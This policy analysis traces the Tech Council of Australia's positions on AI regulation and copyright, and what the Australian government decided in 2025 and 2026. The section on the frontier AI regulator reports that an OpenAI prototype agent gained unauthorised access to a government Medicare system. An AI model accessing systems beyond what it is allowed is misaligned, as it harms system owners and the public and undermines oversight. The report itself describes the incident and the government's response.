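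The Financial Services Council, which represents investment and superannuation firms, chose framework legislation. It wanted the law to have "a light touch", with principles instead of detailed rules and plenty of room for self-regulation. The Tech Council had avoided that label.

Much of the support for an act came from consumer and research groups. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), CHOICE, the country's best-known consumer group, called for standalone legislation as well as reforms to consumer and privacy law. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) also recommends an act. The MEAA, the union for journalists and artists, supported an act too and said that people were already using generative AI to steal its members' work.

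| Legal option | Body | What else it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laws or framework legislation | Tech Council | Coordination between established regulators |
| Framework legislation | Financial Services Council | Principles and self-regulation |
| Standalone act | CHOICE | An AI Commissioner, a digital ombudsman and bans on unacceptable uses |
| Standalone act | Per Capita | An AI Commissioner and a list of high-risk settings |
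| Standalone act | Australian Academy of Science | A national plan for Australian AI capability |
| Standalone act | MEAA | Rules that work with workplace, copyright and privacy law |

CHOICE's request for bans did not necessarily conflict with the Tech Council's position. The council opposed "wide-scale" bans, but a company could oppose a moratorium on a whole technology and still accept a short list of prohibited uses. The EU, for example, prohibits particular practices, such as emotion recognition at work and the use of systems that deliberately manipulate people.

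Several other bodies are harder to classify. The Australian Human Rights Commission called mandatory guardrails urgent, although its commissioner had wanted to start from existing law. The Law Council's 2023 submission opposed a comprehensive AI act but called for broadening existing laws and, where necessary, adding targeted ones. AIIA, another technology association, used its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) to support clear, risk-based regulation that left room for innovation.

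The Senate committee wrote that arguments for adapting existing laws came "particularly from the big tech companies", though SBS and the Human Rights Commissioner expressed similar views. The committee saw merit in both framework legislation and an AI act, rejected the option of only amending existing laws, and recommended the act.

Two Coalition senators on the committee, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, were closer to the Tech Council's position. In *Dissenting report*, they wanted an act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They wrote that an act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" and cited the forecast of up to $115 billion a year, which does not measure the effect of regulation. They also thought that good principles would make a list of high-risk uses redundant, whereas the council was more willing to spell out what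 the law would cover.

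## How far did Australian policy follow the council in 2025 and 2026?

The Tech Council got most of what it wanted on general AI regulation in December 2025, when the government chose existing laws over a standalone AI act. It had lost on copyright five weeks earlier. In 2026 the government moved back towards binding rules and proposed a new regulator, but these would cover far fewer companies than the 2024 guardrails would have.

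| Date | Government decision | What the council had asked for | The council's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No copyright exception for AI training | An exception | No statement found |
| December 2025 | Existing laws and an AI Safety Institute | Existing regulators with expert help, and no standalone act | Welcomed the plan |
| July 2026 | Mandatory standards and an Office of AI | Better coordination and clearer rules | No statement found |
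| November 2026 | A regulator for developers of the most capable models | No single AI regulator | No statement found |

### Copyright

Australian copyright law has no general exception for AI training, so a developer who copies a novel into a training set in Australia normally needs the owner's permission. The existing exceptions cover only a few purposes, such as research, criticism and news reporting. A text and data mining exception would let developers copy works for computer analysis, including AI training, without asking or paying. Singapore and Japan have broad exceptions of this kind, and the European Union has one that owners can opt out of.

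The Australian rule applies to copying in Australia. A company can train a model on Australian songs in another country, under that country's law, and then sell the model to Australians. The rule therefore affects where companies train AI more than whether Australians can use it.

The council complained in its 2023 submissions that copyright law had fallen behind international norms, and Scott Farquhar later campaigned publicly on the issue. In a speech to the National Press Club on 30 July 2025, four months after becoming the council's chair, he called for a text and data mining exception and said it could bring in billions of dollars of foreign investment. He also promoted Australia as a place to build data centres for the region.

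Companies have made large investments without the copyright exception. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). An Amazon executive quoted in Capital Brief's *Data centre investment to come with sustainability expectations under National AI Plan* said the company would spend $20 billion on Australian data centres through 2029. These investments weaken the claim that copyright law keeps investors away, but they do not refute it, because data centres also run models trained elsewhere and copyright may still deter training in Australia.

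Authors, musicians, publishers and their unions objected that an exception would take away their right to refuse and their bargaining power. If a developer can legally copy a song for free, it has little reason to buy a licence. Developers reply that a training set can contain millions of works, too many to negotiate over individually. That difficulty is real, but it also supports the case for collective licensing, in which one body collects fees for many owners, as already happens when radio stations play music.

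At the government's economic reform roundtable in August 2025, the council and the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, agreed to look for a way to pay creators whose work trains AI. They did not announce a payment scheme.

In its interim report that month, the Productivity Commission had asked for views on an exception. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled one out on 26 October 2025, before the commission published its final report, and asked a reference group of creators and technology companies to consider paid licensing instead. In its final report, the commission recommended monitoring the issue for three years.

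The government has since hardened its position. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that developers could not train AI on Australian works unless artists controlled the use and the price, and that anything less was theft, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The law firm added that Albanese gave no details of how this would work. Journalists had most of the speech in advance, and Scimex identified the refusal of a copyright waiver as the new announcement.

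A parliamentary committee took the same side in November. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wants companies to pay creators when they train models on their work. The committee also recommended a way to enforce payment, with penalties for companies that do not comply.

The government still shares one of the council's aims. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* tasks the new office with helping to "unlock AI training in Australia", with "strong copyright protections" for creators. Those two goals are compatible only if developers can get licences cheaply and quickly enough to make training in Australia worthwhile.

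### The National AI Plan

In its August 2025 interim report, the Productivity Commission also advised the government to pause the mandatory guardrails. It wanted regulators to finish checking existing laws for gaps, and Parliament to fill any gaps with technology-neutral law, using AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

For the CV scanner, this would mean first asking whether discrimination law can already deal with a biased tool. If it could not, Parliament might change the general law, for instance by making it easier for any rejected applicant to get the reasons for a decision. It would require developers to test hiring software before selling it only if that change failed. The approach avoids duplication, but applicants could wait years for protection.

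The commission gave advice close to the council's position, but was in one respect more cautious about adding regulation, since the council had accepted in 2023 that some new guardrails were necessary.

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, Burrett, Gordon and McQuillen (2025) told clients of the law firm MinterEllison that there would be no standalone AI act. The government would instead consider where existing laws needed strengthening, with a focus on high-risk AI. This set aside the main recommendation of the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), a dedicated law for the whole economy. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its formal response to that report until 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the committee finished.

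That response, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), also addressed the council's concern about compatibility with other countries' rules. Ministers promised to support "interoperability for Australian industry" in their international work on AI.

The plan relied on a new AI Safety Institute, which the government had announced a week earlier with $29.9 million in funding. Its job is to test and monitor advanced AI and to advise ministers and regulators. The institute is similar to the expert group that the council proposed in 2023, and neither would have the power to enforce the law.

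Most AI-specific guidance stayed voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists the main documents as the AI Ethics Principles of 2019, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 and the Guidance for AI Adoption of 2025. Burrett and colleagues nevertheless expected organisations to face growing pressure to be open about their AI systems and to test and supervise them.

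The council welcomed the plan. According to Capital Brief, it expected "key practical outcomes" from measures to improve skills and support investment.

But by February 2026 the council was asking for more. Its director of policy and government affairs, Lucinda Longcroft, called for regulatory clarity to encourage investment, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Tech Council of Australia Calls for Greater AI Consultation* (2026). The council also wanted the government to work more closely with industry on how AI would affect jobs and productivity. The request for clarity makes sense even after a win, because companies knew which law the government would not pass but still could not tell which existing laws would change or when.

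### Mandatory standards and an Office of AI

Albanese announced the next change on 15 July 2026. *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would build on the government's existing expectations for data centres. The government intends to legislate these standards, so they would not be voluntary. At that stage the clearest requirements concerned energy and water use at large data centres and protection for creators.

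The new Office of AI, in the prime minister's department, coordinates the design of the standards across government, which addresses the council's 2023 complaint about poor coordination. The standards are harder to compare with the council's position, because rules on a data centre's water supply have little bearing on whether Australia should have a standalone AI act.

The government also kept working through existing protections. In the same month, its ministers published a list of AI safety priorities, which they described as accelerating work already under way.

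### A regulator for frontier AI

The larger departure came on 10 November 2026, when Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government Medicare system in June, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Ministers then commissioned a rapid review, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

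Under the planned law, frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents

The regulator could impose significant penalties. The reviewers also asked the government to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches and mandatory reporting of "misaligned behavior", which broadly means a model acting against its developer's intentions.

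These duties resemble the 2024 proposals for general-purpose models, except that the government now wants independent evaluation. In 2024 it left open who would do the checking. But a small company selling a CV scanner would probably have no new duties under the November plan, although the 2024 guardrails would have covered it.

The council opposed a single AI regulator, and the government now plans a regulator just for AI. This could be seen as a partial defeat for the council. Its warnings about cost, and about one agency drawing staff away from others, also apply to a small specialist body, though less strongly. But the council was arguing against a regulator for every risky use of AI, from hiring to medicine, and the new body would leave most of those uses to existing regulators.

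The council's comparison with manufacturing, where different regulators oversee different products, is less useful in the Medicare case. The agent came from a prototype OpenAI was still training, so there was no product and no obvious industry regulator. Existing law might still punish unauthorised access to a computer, but that would not by itself make a developer warn the government quickly.

In its 2023 submission to New South Wales, the council had also listed outside audits and testing before release as habits of careful companies. The council would therefore struggle to call independent evaluation unreasonable in principle, although it could still object to who does the evaluation, what it costs or how the law defines frontier AI.

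The council has no readily available statement on the July or November announcements. Kate Cornick had been chief executive since May, so the positions Damian Kassabgi took in 2025 are only a rough guide to its views on them. There is also no readily available record of the council giving evidence to the parliamentary committee on AI. The Queenslander's *‘Narrow’ view of AI costing Australians, inquiry told* (2026) reported in October that peak bodies were due to appear, but this does not show that the council was one of them. Individual companies commented on both announcements, but not on behalf of the council, whose members would be affected very differently. For example, Google develops frontier models, while most Australian start-ups only use them.

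The committee's final report, which Dynamic Business covered on 24 November, contains more than 40 recommendations. It supports the proposed regulator and recommends a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. None of this is law yet. *Australia to legislate safety rules for frontier AI* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Cornelius Mare, an executive at the security company Fortinet, expected more detail on the legislation in 2027.

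### Did the council influence these decisions?

The council had access to politicians. Industry minister Tim Ayres, who replaced Ed Husic in May 2025, spoke at its National Tech Summit in Sydney and thanked Farquhar and Kassabgi for hosting the event (*Address at the National Tech Summit*). Earlier, while Kate Pounder was chief executive, the council and the Business Council of Australia hosted the launch of a cross-party group of parliamentarians interested in technology, according to Drastic News' *New Parliamentary Friendship Group on Tech and Innovation*. Farquhar also attended the August 2025 roundtable.

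This kind of access is normal for a peak body, and the council's opponents had it too, including union leaders who sat at the same roundtable. Speeches and launches are evidence that ministers and members of parliament listened to the council, but not that anyone changed a decision as a result.

Pounder, the council's former head, later moved to OpenAI, which has a direct interest in Australian AI policy. Someone who has spent years in those debates would know the relevant officials. But Pounder came from a lobby group, not from a government office that regulated OpenAI, so the move is weak evidence about the decisions of 2025. It also did not protect OpenAI from the political reaction to the Medicare case.

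Critics have mostly inferred influence from policy outcomes. Digital Rights Watch said in its *Media Release* (2025) that the National AI Plan "folds to Big Tech" and would allow AI training on public and private data "with no guardrails". The group was right that the plan contained few binding duties, and it credited the government with proposing more power for regulators and further privacy reform. But the release relies on the plan's contents as evidence and cites no meeting or document that connects them to lobbying. The government had also refused the copyright exception five weeks earlier, so it had not given the industry everything it wanted on training data.

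The 2026 parliamentary inquiry drew similar suspicion. The Point's *AI Select Committee*, published by the Australia Institute, a progressive think tank, suggested in its headline that the hearings might have become "a corporate sales pitch". But the committee's recommendations on copyright and the regulator make it hard to argue that the industry controlled the outcome.

Several other causes could explain the December 2025 plan. The Productivity Commission had recommended a pause, and the government was looking for ways to raise productivity. Husic, who had proposed the guardrails, was no longer the minister. Canada's AI bill, one of the models for the 2024 proposals, had lapsed in January 2025, which weakened the argument that Australia needed an act to match other countries. New Kerala's *Australia's AI Future* (2025) links the plan to a report warning that regulation could cost the economy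 billions. If that was the commission's report, the link is plausible, although the commission could not estimate the effect of regulation directly.

Support for the plan also came from outside the industry. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) welcomed its promise to put workers first and urged the government to use existing laws against large technology companies, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. Eleven months later, the ACTU also praised the new regulator in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*. Organisations often welcome announcements from a government they want to keep working with, so neither statement reveals much about what the unions would have chosen. But the statements make it harder to claim that only technology companies wanted the December plan.

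The council campaigned on both copyright and the guardrails, so the government's decisions on them offer a rough test of its influence. On the guardrails, the Productivity Commission, the big banks and the Coalition senators broadly agreed with the council, and the government moved towards its position. On copyright, the council lost to creators and the union movement, which has close ties to the governing Labor Party. This suggests that the council is more likely to succeed when other powerful groups agree with it. Two decisions are too few to establish that, and the council may have helped to persuade some of its allies, since the commission takes submissions from industry.

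The main cause is much clearer for November 2026, because the government commissioned the review in response to the Medicare case and adopted all the review's recommendations. Public opinion probably mattered too. Albanese told reporters that "social licence is absolutely critical", and The Straits Times described a growing backlash over data centres and the ethics of AI companies.
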